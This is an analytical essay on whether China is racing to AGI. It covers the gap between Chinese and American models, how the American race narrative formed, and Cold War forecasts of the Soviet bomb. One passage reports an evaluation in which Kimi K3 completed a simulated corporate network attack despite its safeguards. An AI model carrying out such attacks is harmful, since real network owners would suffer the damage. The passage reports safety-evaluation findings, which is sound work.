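Two Chinese models released in the summer of 2026 came close to the best American ones: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 16 June and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 16 July. In September, an article in The Wire China called them another "shock" for anyone who had thought Chinese labs weren't focused on the frontier or had fallen far behind. The article attributed this misconception to analyses that take Beijing's emphasis on deploying AI as a sign that China is "not AGI-pilled".

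### What the releases refute

Someone who says that China isn't AGI-pilled could mean that its leaders don't expect AGI soon, or that its companies aren't trying to build it. The releases are some evidence that the companies are trying, but very little evidence of what the leaders expect.

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, says he named the company for its "moonshot" mission to reach AGI. Gordon (2026) reports in Fortune that Moonshot raised $2 billion in May, and that its backers include Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and the venture capital firm HSG. These investors would want Moonshot to have an excellent model whatever the Politburo thought of AGI. Moonshot was therefore about equally likely to release Kimi K3 whether China's leaders were racing to AGI or mainly wanted applications.

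Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai days after K3 came out. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* calls it his most substantive speech on AI so far. He called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to make AI more secure. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes China's vision as AI that stays under human control, which in practice means the control of Party bodies, and doesn't train itself into a superintelligence. Xi was addressing foreign governments, so the speech is limited evidence of his plans, but nothing in it suggests that K3 came from a decision to race.

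The looser claim about companies has held up less well. In April, three months before K3, Chan (2026) told a committee of the House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers and "China's AI industry as a whole" were more focused on efficiency, adoption and physical products than on AGI. He named DeepSeek and Alibaba as companies that also talk about AGI, and in February he had named Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax as well. Only a handful of Chinese companies can build a frontier model, and most of those say they want AGI. Chan's statement may still be true of the industry as a whole, since most of its thousands of companies sell applications.

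Martin Chorzempa, who calls himself an "outlier", thinks most people underestimate how seriously Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement. In an interview with Thompson, he cited the stated goals of DeepSeek and Moonshot and what other labs say on their earnings calls. Thompson published the interview two months after K3 came out, so the release doesn't seem to have persuaded most of Chorzempa's colleagues. The belief he disputes is also common in China. According to Qian in ChinaTalk, many Chinese AI governance researchers still thought in 2026 that DeepSeek, and perhaps Z.ai, were the only labs there pursuing AGI.

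Most of Chorzempa's evidence is what executives say, and executives have reason to sound ambitious. K3 makes their statements more believable, because Moonshot has put a great deal of money and effort into frontier models. But it doesn't prove that Moonshot is pursuing AGI, since a company that only wanted customers would also want a model that good.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Two days after K3's release, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. K3 had beaten leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). But broader tests show that American models were still several months ahead.

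Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail proprietary ones. He took each open model's score on an index of benchmarks and found the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. The leading open-weight model is Chinese. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when the company published its weights on 4 November 2026, compared with 95 days for K3 at its release. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so estimates depend partly on when someone makes them.

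Other measurements mostly show a wider gap:

- Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January.
- The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).
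- In May CAISI had put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind.
- Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills on simulated networks. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the Chinese model, released in October, matches an Anthropic model from June.

In late 2026, Chinese models appear to trail the best American ones by about three months on broad indexes and somewhat more on harder tests. On some indexes the gap is smaller. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported in October that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on one of these, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

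The choice of test matters because Chinese models are much closer to American ones on some tasks than on others. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so the private test is probably the better guide. All these figures cover only released models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

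Specialists who followed the models closely had little reason to be shocked by K3. In his April testimony, Chan put Chinese models "several months or more" behind, an estimate that has held up well. Asia Society reported before K3 that the gap had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. K3 was most likely to surprise people who had inferred the state of Chinese labs from the government's priorities.

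### Old documents and secret projects

AI changes so quickly that a two-year-old document can be badly out of date. In early 2025, the Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate cited a 2023 *People's Daily* article that described general-purpose AI as still in its "early stages". The Believer objected that the article was almost two years old and cited a newer one. The objection was fair, since DeepSeek had released R1 in the meantime, but the newer article also proved little about the government's plans.

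In February 2026 Chan wrote about "the missing AGI in China's AI policies", but the five-year plan published the next month called for exploring paths to general AI. He can reasonably reply that exploring isn't racing and that the Chinese term is ambiguous. Still, in April he told Congress that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI", which was too strong a statement to make a month after the plan came out.

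Governments also keep some projects out of their published documents, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. China's work on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique used to make the most advanced chips, is a smaller example of what documents can leave out. Chan told the House committee that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine, though it was probably years from commercial use. His source was a Reuters report, not an official text. The government has been open about the aim, and its five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. Someone who read only such plans would have known what China wanted but could easily have missed how far it had got.

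Chan does not think Beijing is hiding a race to AGI in the same way. Officials use the term openly, several state-run institutes have it in their names, and a government that wanted to hide its interest would presumably stop executives from talking about AGI. This is a good argument against a secret interest in AGI but a weaker one against a secret project, since American labs talk about AGI constantly and still conceal their methods. A better reason to doubt there is a secret project is that one large enough to reach AGI first would probably need a great many chips, which are harder to hide than a document.

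### Expecting Beijing to behave as it did before

China specialists often use the government's past actions to predict what it will do next. This usually works because most policies change slowly. Chan points out that the AI+ initiative closely resembles "Internet+", a 2015 programme that promoted internet use in industry and public services. Earlier campaigns for "informatization" and "digitization" had similar aims. He concludes that Beijing sees AI as one more powerful tool of this kind.

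Some Chinese researchers make a related argument about catching up. At a conference in January 2026, Yang Qiang said that the internet had started in America but that China soon led in consumer applications such as WeChat. On this view, China can let America reach AGI first and still catch up.

The comparison with the internet fails if AI can do the research that produces better AI, because a latecomer might then fall further behind the leader. If China's leaders came to believe this, they would have good reason to abandon their old priorities, and the history of Internet+ doesn't help predict when that might happen. China's leaders can also change policy quickly. In December 2022 the Party dropped zero-COVID within weeks, after defending it for nearly three years.

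The past is still useful evidence. China's leaders have seen several years of rapid progress in AI and still put applications first, so their priorities have already stayed the same through some large surprises. But a specialist who relies on continuity should be less confident about 2028 than about next year, particularly if AI research becomes mostly automated in between.

### Frontier research described as deployment

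The Shanghai Innovation Institute described the research behind its new neural network designs in terms of AI agents and the AI+ adoption targets, so a specialist who sorted research by its vocabulary would count it as deployment. But according to Qian in ChinaTalk, the system also records how agents use tools and feeds the records directly back into the model's training, which the institute calls a "self-evolving closed loop".

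CSET makes a broader version of this point in a reply to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre. Both had praised China for applying AI throughout society while American companies fixated on AGI. CSET's analysts agree that the United States relies too heavily on language models, but say that China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". They think China is applying AI widely while also pursuing AGI by several routes, including embodied AI.

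If some scientists are right that embodied AI will lead to AGI, a robot in a factory is both an application and an experiment. So Schmidt and Shanahan were wrong if they took China's interest in applications to mean it had given up on AGI. Neither is a China specialist, and Schmidt spent his career in technology, so China specialists aren't the only people who make this mistake.

CSET's reply is weaker evidence on whether China is racing. Spreading money across many routes to AGI looks more like a long-term research programme than a sprint, though the Manhattan Project also pursued several ways of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how much China spends on each route and how soon it expects results.

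Analysts can overcorrect for this error. If talk of deployment can conceal work on AGI, an analyst could take every subsidy for a factory robot as evidence of a race. One reader of Qian's essay on ChinaTalk sensibly objected that China doesn't necessarily have a settled national path to AGI that determines where money goes just because many researchers talk about world models and robots. The Shanghai institute's case is persuasive because it rests on what the system does, which an analyst can check without guessing at hidden meanings.

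### Important work that looks routine

However, an analyst needs some technical knowledge to judge what a system does. MiniMax uses AI to write 80 per cent of its new code, which sounds like an ordinary way to save on engineers to someone who knows it as a commercial company. A technologist would want to know whether the code included experiments on new models, because automating those could speed up the next model. Since the code could have been mostly for apps, the figure alone doesn't justify the view of another reader of Qian's essay, who thought it should have caused more alarm in Washington.

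Research on efficiency is easier to misjudge. In his testimony, Chan treats efficiency as one of several races that China is running instead of the race to AGI. He cites a Moonshot design that lets a model handle up to a million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) at once with much less compute and memory. But labs tend to use such savings to build smarter models, as Amodei says of American companies. For a lab that can't buy enough chips, efficiency may be the main way to stay near the frontier. Chan understands the technology well, and he says himself that Chinese labs are trying to get more performance from limited compute. But his categories separate the race for cheap AI from the race to AGI, when the same research can belong to both.

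### Could access or sympathy bias specialists?

Specialists who work in China need visas, interviews and invitations, and may fear losing that access if they anger Beijing. Those who favour engagement with China also have reason to hope that it isn't racing, because a race would make cooperation harder. Either motive could lead a specialist to play down signs of Chinese interest in AGI.

Contacts can mislead. At the Shanghai conference in July, the leaders of Chinese labs told Graylin and colleagues that the government wasn't pressing them to stop releasing open models, while news outlets were reporting that Beijing was considering restricting exports of China's most advanced models. The lab leaders may not have known, or they may have wanted to reassure their visitors. A commenter on ChinaTalk who had attended Track II dialogues (unofficial talks between experts from rival countries) judged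 from them that sceptics outnumber believers, but admitted that this was "hardly dispositive". People free to attend such talks may not be typical of those who make policy.

These anecdotes show how a bias could arise, but not that it has distorted specialists' conclusions. Graylin and colleagues reported the discrepancy themselves and warned that China's commitment to open models might not last, which people protecting their access wouldn't usually do. Chan's argument relies mostly on public documents, chip imports and open models, so anyone can check it without travelling to China. A better test would be whether specialists who travel to China disagree about AGI with equally qualified ones who can't, although any disagreement could also come from what the travellers learned there.

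### The signs specialists said to watch

Many specialists said openly that the picture could change. In February, Chan named three signs that Beijing had started to race:

- It would import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could.
- It would take over companies' data centres and centralise their compute.
- It would turn from open models to closed ones, to protect its advantage.

There was no clear evidence of the first two signs by November, and the third hasn't appeared either. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are all open-weight, and Xi promoted open source again in July.

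Open models are weaker evidence against a race than Chan suggests, though. A country in the lead would give away its advantage by publishing its best model, but a country three months behind would reveal much less that its rival doesn't already have, and it would gain users and developers around the world.

A move to closed models would also be hard to interpret, because a government that worries about disorder might well restrict a model capable of cyberattacks for reasons unrelated to AGI. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3, once inside a simulated company network with no active defenders, completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. ChinaTalk discussed three paths for Beijing: letting open releases continue, limiting powerful models to trusted partners as Anthropic did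 with Mythos, and nationalising the labs. Nationalisation would be the best evidence of a race, especially if the state also pooled the labs' chips.

Chan's signs all concern the government, so nobody could have used them to predict K3. Qian recommends paying less attention to whether official documents mention AGI and more to "real capability signals". For a lab like Moonshot, these would include its technical papers, its results on private tests and the share of its compute it uses for research.

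## Whose expertise shaped the American account of a race

The claim that China is racing to AGI has circulated in Washington since at least 2017. Its main statements are a warning that Sam Altman reportedly gave intelligence officials that year, a national commission's report in 2021, the chip controls of October 2022, a call for an AGI Manhattan Project in November 2024, and OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration in 2025. China specialists contributed to several of these, but they mostly provided evidence about chips, money and military power, and the beliefs about AGI came largely from technologists.

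### Altman's warning in 2017

In 2026 the New Yorker reported that Altman had repeatedly told American intelligence officials, beginning in 2017, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* that when officials asked for a source, Altman replied, "I've heard things." Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, according to Kanchwala's *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026). One official who looked into the claim concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch".

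Landymore claims slightly more than the quotation supports when he writes that the official thought Altman had made it all up. Altman may have heard a rumour, or a garbled account of the State Council's AI plan of July 2017, which listed general AI among its research topics. The story also depends on one magazine's reporting of private conversations. But if the report is accurate, the earliest known version of the claim came from a technologist who was asking for money and offered no evidence about China.

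According to the same investigation, Greg Brockman, another OpenAI leader, proposed in 2017 that the company play powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for its technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called it a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation would have to fund the company because refusing would be dangerous. OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit. So people at the company had already noticed that a race between governments could benefit whoever supplied the technology.

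### From AI rivalry to an AGI race

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in 2026, gives the fullest account of the industry's part in what followed. Transformer discloses that its primary funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, which also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. Coefficient Giving was formerly called Open Philanthropy, one of the organisations the article describes as influencing policy. Much of the article is based on a paper that the author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, which was still forthcoming when the article came out, so readers couldn't check its evidence.

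In this account, American fears began with the State Council's 2017 plan, which set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. A sponsored article in The Atlantic, from the defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank, compared AI competition with China to the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. These people were responding to a real Chinese plan, and they were discussing AI in general rather than AGI.

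The same is true of the National Security Commission on AI, which reported in 2021. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and many of its members came from industry. They warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", and recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. China's published plans were enough to justify concern about its progress in AI. Schmidt has since criticised American companies for fixating on AGI, so he is unlikely to have originated the idea that China is racing to build it.

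The chip controls of October 2022 are harder to classify. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the key work to several people whose careers overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford and worked at Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers at the White House. CSET employs translators and analysts who read Chinese sources, so the group had access to specialist knowledge of China, but it was also exposed to the belief that AI might become extraordinarily dangerous.

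According to Transformer, the Biden administration's strategy was partly a response to the prospect of AGI. But Transformer also reports that this concern grew among key officials after ChatGPT's release, which came a month after the controls. Concern about AGI therefore explains the later tightening of controls better than it explains the original decision, though it may have mattered to Matheny and a few others from the start.

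In public, officials could defend the controls without mentioning AGI. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said America was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and advanced chip design, and "We cannot let them catch up," according to an Atlantic Council memo. A government can want to keep a lead in an important technology whatever its rival plans to do with it.

According to Transformer, three more ideas had become popular in policy circles by the end of Biden's term: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance. All three are about the technology and its effects, so an official could accept them and conclude that China must be racing without reading anything by a Chinese leader.

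### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commissioners wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give the project the Pentagon's highest priority for supplies. All 12 commissioners approved the report, which covered subjects as different as Taiwan and unsafe toys. They had heard 59 expert witnesses that year.

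*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, says people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* brought the idea to a wide audience in June 2024. Gladstone's team interviewed more than 100 people about how to run one. The Washington Times (2025) lists lab researchers and executives, intelligence officers, hackers, lawyers and special forces operators among them. The list is incomplete, but the expertise on it is useful for protecting an American project and much less useful for finding out whether China has one.

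The commissioners set out their evidence on AI in the report's technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). They found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. Chinese officials wanted to expand the country's computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025, but the chapter quotes two China analysts, Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer, who thought buying chips on the scale of the American labs was "largely out of reach" for Chinese companies. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, put Chinese firms at least two years behind. Baidu's Robin Li complained that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them.

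This is good evidence of a large national effort in AI, but not of a race to AGI. Some of it suggests the government isn't racing, since a government that was would hardly leave scarce chips spread across dozens of competing models.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, was less cautious than the chapter, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong 2024). He was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the American military.

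The journalist Garrison Lovely challenged Helberg the same day, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in passages recommending that America build it. He asked why the commission hadn't included solid evidence for Helberg's statement, if there was any. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

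Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commissioners refer to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and call OpenAI "a closed model", though it is a company. They define AGI both as AI at least as good as people and as AI that surpasses the smartest people at every task, so it is unclear what the project would have to achieve. These mistakes suggest that the commission was short of technical expertise too, even though its main recommendation was about technology.

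Lovely's own reading of Chinese policy is weaker. He argues that China was aiming for ordinary industrial growth, because the 2017 plan's target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry by 2030 was close to market forecasts. He leaves out the plan's target of 10 trillion yuan for related industries. A seven-year-old target was also a poor guide to what Beijing wanted in 2024. But his main criticism still holds, because Helberg had made the claim and needed to support it.

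The commissioners also received classified briefings, so they may have seen evidence they couldn't publish. Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who proposed the project, gave Axios (2025) a different kind of reason in February. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to find out. He would have had less need to say this if the agencies had already told the commission about a Chinese AGI project.

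In May Kuiken went further, saying he assumed that China's "best is behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times. He was treating the project as insurance, which can be worth buying against an unlikely danger, and he put its cost at $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. DeepSeek had released R1 two months after the report came out, which made the possibility of a surprise look more serious. But R1 was a surprise about what a Chinese company could do, not about what Beijing intended. And if analysts always assume that China is hiding something better, no evidence could persuade them that it isn't racing.

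The project soon stopped being the commission's first recommendation. In 2025 that was a new economic statecraft agency, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Kuiken and Randall Schriver, by then the commission's vice-chair and chair, promoted the 2026 report in November. According to USCC's record of their appearances, they warned that American chips and AI could strengthen China's military, a danger that would exist even if nobody ever built AGI.

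### What the China specialists supplied

The commission included China specialists and cited their work. Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist who has written about Chinese power for decades, was a member and voted for the report, as did all the others. The technology chapter cites Matt Sheehan on data and Jeffrey Ding on the weaknesses of a Chinese language model. It also draws on CSET for information on Huawei's chips, government investment and military contracts.

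At the commission's February 2024 hearing on emerging technologies, Luong (2024), then at CSET, testified about AI investment, the institutions behind China's commercial AI, and how Beijing governs the technology. She and two CSET colleagues had found that most of the government's investment funds failed to meet their ambitions because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and incompetent management. The commissioners quoted this finding. It would have been a good reason to doubt that Beijing could run an efficient AGI project, but they didn't apply it to that question.

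Luong later joined the commission's staff, and her next paper on the subject, *Two Loops* (2026), fits poorly with the commission's 2024 recommendation. She distinguishes AGI from the "general AI" of Chinese policy, which she says is about goals such as raising manufacturing productivity. She describes a Chinese strategy of winning through cheap open models and widespread use, then using the resulting data from factories and robots to improve the models. She leaves open whether Beijing prefers this strategy or has adopted it because chips are scarce.

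Luong's distinction relies on the 2022 CSET report by William Hannas and his colleagues. Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang have since said that Chinese writers use the two terms interchangeably, so the distinction is less secure than the paper makes it seem. But the rest of her argument doesn't depend on it. She thinks that the contest over AI will shape the balance of power for decades, and that American chip controls do little to stop China from building up industrial data. A China specialist can therefore make a strong case for rivalry without saying that Beijing is racing to AGI.

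The military case doesn't depend on AGI either. CSET examined almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020, and found 119 directly related to AI. More than a third of those were for autonomous vehicles, and another 17 per cent for intelligence and surveillance systems. USCC describes how such systems could help China find American forces quickly in a war over Taiwan. CSET's sample is small and predates ChatGPT, but it shows that the Chinese military was buying AI for ordinary military purposes. The commissioners also note that security uses probably need only a fraction of the computing power of commercial AI, so a smuggled shipment too small to affect the pursuit of AGI could still matter to the Chinese military.

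Hannas and Chang were the specialists best placed to support Helberg, but the chapter does not use their findings in its discussion of Chinese AI models. The commission recommended a race to AGI without using the best Chinese-language evidence for one. Transformer also omits their research, which would challenge the specialists it quotes on Chinese strategy, most of whom doubt that there is a race. It mentions CSET only as an influence on American policy.

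### Belief, business and missing expertise

Critics usually explain the American account by saying that its supporters sincerely believe it, profit from it, or don't know enough about China.

The case that commercial interest shaped the American account is strongest for OpenAI. Its 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every policy the company proposed, according to Transformer. The proposals included faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules for training data. Otherwise, OpenAI wrote, as quoted by The Wire China, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". OpenAI's statement that China was determined to overtake America by 2030 matches the goal in the State Council's 2017 plan. But that plan concerns AI in general, so the statement is weak support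 for a claim about AGI and even weaker support for changing copyright law.

Other companies used the argument against regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran similar advertisements against state AI laws. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, said it was an open secret in Washington that adding the word "China" to a proposal gets it done.

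Companies also use the same rivalry to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants America to keep advanced chips from China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each policy suits the company that recommends it. This is good evidence that commercial interest affects what companies ask for, but it doesn't show that executives such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei are insincere about China.

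Funding is a poor guide to anyone's conclusions here, because Open Philanthropy has funded both sides. It paid for work at CSET and RAND, two of the institutions that shaped Biden's policy, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Under its new name, it pays for much of the journalism at Transformer, which calls the AGI race overstated.

Sincere belief in AGI explains much of what happened under Biden, but the idea of a race outlasted that belief. Several officials who took over in 2025 doubted that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy, redefined winning as having the world run on American technology. Yet the first line of the Action Plan, published that summer, says the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI, which suggests that the idea of a race did not rest only on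 beliefs about AGI.

Technologists still had direct access to the president. In a 25-minute call shortly before the inauguration, Altman told Trump that the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's administration, according to three people familiar with the call (The Japan Times, 2025). A forecast like that can make a Chinese race to AGI seem urgent to a politician even if nobody on the call knows what Xi expects.

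A lack of specialists is the least convincing of the three explanations, at least in its simple form. Washington often heard from specialists, but usually on other questions. The commission's 2024 hearing covered "Current and Emerging Technologies". At an April 2026 House committee hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", Chan said that, in his view, China's policymakers weren't aiming for AGI. Witnesses at such hearings can describe chips, theft and investment accurately without anyone examining the members' assumptions about Beijing's intentions.

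### "China won't slow down"

These assumptions became urgent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace its progress. Thompson kept hearing the reply that America can't slow down because China won't, and he spent two weeks consulting a dozen experts on China and AI about it.

China specialists have no special authority on whether America needs to slow down at all, which is a technical judgment. The case for slowing down alone depends partly on how much America would lose if China caught up. Someone who thinks the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate for good will refuse to give up even a three-month lead, while someone who doubts this, as Sheehan does, might accept a short delay in return for safer systems. Jordan Schneider, who founded ChinaTalk, told Thompson that the people building AI in the West have been deeply shaped by the science fiction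 they read when young. He called this "sort of a hot take", and it is speculation about their motives, but it would help explain why they are so reluctant to let America slow down alone.

Beijing's rejection of Amodei's appeal gives some support to the claim that China won't slow down. But he had combined the appeal with his request for tighter chip controls, which a government that is behind has every reason to refuse. The rejection is therefore weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept equal limits on both countries that each could verify.

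Even if China isn't racing to AGI, it might also refuse to slow down because it wants better factories and hospitals. China specialists who show that Beijing isn't racing therefore haven't refuted the argument, though they may have shown that a deal would be easier than it looks. If Beijing mainly wants applications, it might accept limits on automated AI research without giving up much, as long as it could keep using AI in its economy. If it is racing to AGI, it would have to give up what it wants most.

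Talks between the two governments are some evidence on which is true. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but the USCC complained that year of China's "surface-level engagement". Chinese officials hadn't publicly answered an American appeal for a commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control. In the spring of 2026, the two countries were considering new official discussions, with Scott Bessent leading the American side, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Transformer. The Super Intelligence Dialogue followed in September, along with a channel for reporting incidents, and in November Trump said he and Xi had agreed on joint guardrails.

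The talks show that Beijing will negotiate about AI risks with a country it considers hostile, which many people who say "China won't" seem not to expect. They don't show that China would slow down, because neither government has announced a limit on how fast its companies may improve their models. Washington could better test that by offering a specific limit on frontier research, with inspections, and seeing how Beijing answers.

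Officials in Beijing can make the same argument with the countries reversed. They could cite stronger documents than Helberg did, including a congressional commission's call to race to AGI. In the summer of 2025, Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

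## Soviet specialists and weapons scientists in the Cold War

Nobody can yet check who is right about what China's leaders want. But Americans argued for four decades about what Soviet leaders wanted and what they could build, and many of those questions have since been answered through archives, defectors and events. The Americans who argued included specialists on the Soviet Union, scientists who had built nuclear weapons, and officials with neither background.

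Soviet specialists' best-known method was Kremlinology, the study of a secretive leadership through small public signs. A Kremlinologist might note who stood near Stalin at a parade, the order in which *Pravda* listed Politburo members, or when a familiar slogan disappeared. China specialists now read *People's Daily* in much the same way. Some Soviet specialists also had firsthand knowledge, such as the diplomats George Kennan and Charles Bohlen, who spoke Russian and had served for years in Moscow.

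### When would the Soviet Union have an atomic bomb?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than nearly everyone in Washington expected. Predicting the date mainly required judging Soviet capability, but it also required judging how much Stalin was willing to sacrifice for a bomb.

The CIA asked nuclear physicists and engineers, many of whom had worked on the Manhattan Project, to estimate when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that their first estimate, in October 1946, was between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 most probable and mid-1950 the earliest possible, so their estimates had become more precise but less accurate. They repeated this forecast five days before the first Soviet test. Burr (2009) found that they repeated it again on 20 September, three weeks after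 the test and three days before President Truman announced it.

The analysts' main mistake was to trust prewar geological surveys suggesting that the Soviet Union had very little good uranium ore. An informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making 30 tons of extremely pure calcium a month. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium. Shipping papers showed three railway cars of it leaving for a uranium plant near Moscow.

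In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium seemed to be meant for two large reactors, but they decided that a project of that size was impossible because the known ore reserves couldn't support it. In fact the Soviet Union was mining low-grade but usable ore in the Urals. Steury suggests that the analysts, as scientists, were used to hard data and uncomfortable with reports from agents. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked with them, blamed hubris.

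Steury also thinks the analysts went wrong by using the American project as a timetable, but the timetable was almost exactly right and their mistake was in the starting date. The United States took about 31 months to get from its first small reactor, in December 1942, to its first bomb test. The analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had got no further than a small reactor by June 1947, added 31 months and made January 1950 the earliest possible date for a Soviet test. The first Soviet reactor had started up on 25 December 1946, and adding 31 months to that date gives late July 1949, about a month before the real test.

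General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, gave a much less accurate estimate. In November 1945 he told the Senate that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years to build an atomic bomb if it worked in secret. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, traces his confidence to what American industrialists told him. A manager at the chemical company DuPont, which had built an ammonia plant in Moscow, told Groves that Soviet workers let machinery "pound itself to death". DuPont's president said that 10,000 to 15,000 other companies had helped DuPont build the plutonium works at Hanford.

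Houghton calls this a classic case of mirror imaging, because Groves assumed that the Soviet Union would have to build a bomb the American way. But one of the industrialists' estimates was quite good. In June 1945, DuPont's president thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford if they already had the basic plans, which meant June 1949 at the earliest. Soviet spies had obtained a good deal of information about the American project.

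Some physicists did better than Groves because they had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and respected them. Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Leo Szilard said in 1945 that the Soviets might need six years to build a bomb, and that Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said in 1946 that they would need five, so both forecasts pointed to 1951. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel prizewinner at General Electric who had recently visited the Soviet Union, guessed three years, according to Time's *World War III Preview*, and was almost exactly right. Other physicists were badly wrong. Arthur Compton, who had directed the laboratory that built the first reactor, said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Robert Oppenheimer expected them to need "a long time", and later admitted that this was a bad guess.

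There is little evidence of what Soviet specialists thought. According to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), many Kremlinologists were saying in 1948 that a Soviet bomb was "five to ten years" away, or 1953 at the earliest. The post doesn't name them, but if it is right, their estimates were less accurate than Szilard's.

Yet the forecasters missed some political factors. Gordin says Groves correctly identified what would slow the Soviet project, including the shortage of uranium and the ruined economy, but didn't allow for Stalin's ability to starve civilian industry, strip factories from Eastern Europe and send prospectors across Central Asia without worrying about public opinion. The forecasters also left out espionage, which Burr thinks saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without the spies, the physicists who predicted 1951 might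 have been right.

The same CIA office was much better at judging Soviet intentions. Throughout the late 1940s its analysts said Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Steury reports that later research has vindicated them. They got little credit because they had misjudged the Soviet bomb program and then failed to foresee the Korean War.

### The hydrogen bomb

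The Soviet test made American officials consider building a hydrogen bomb, a weapon 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as an atomic bomb. Their decision depended partly on whether Stalin would build one even if the United States held back.

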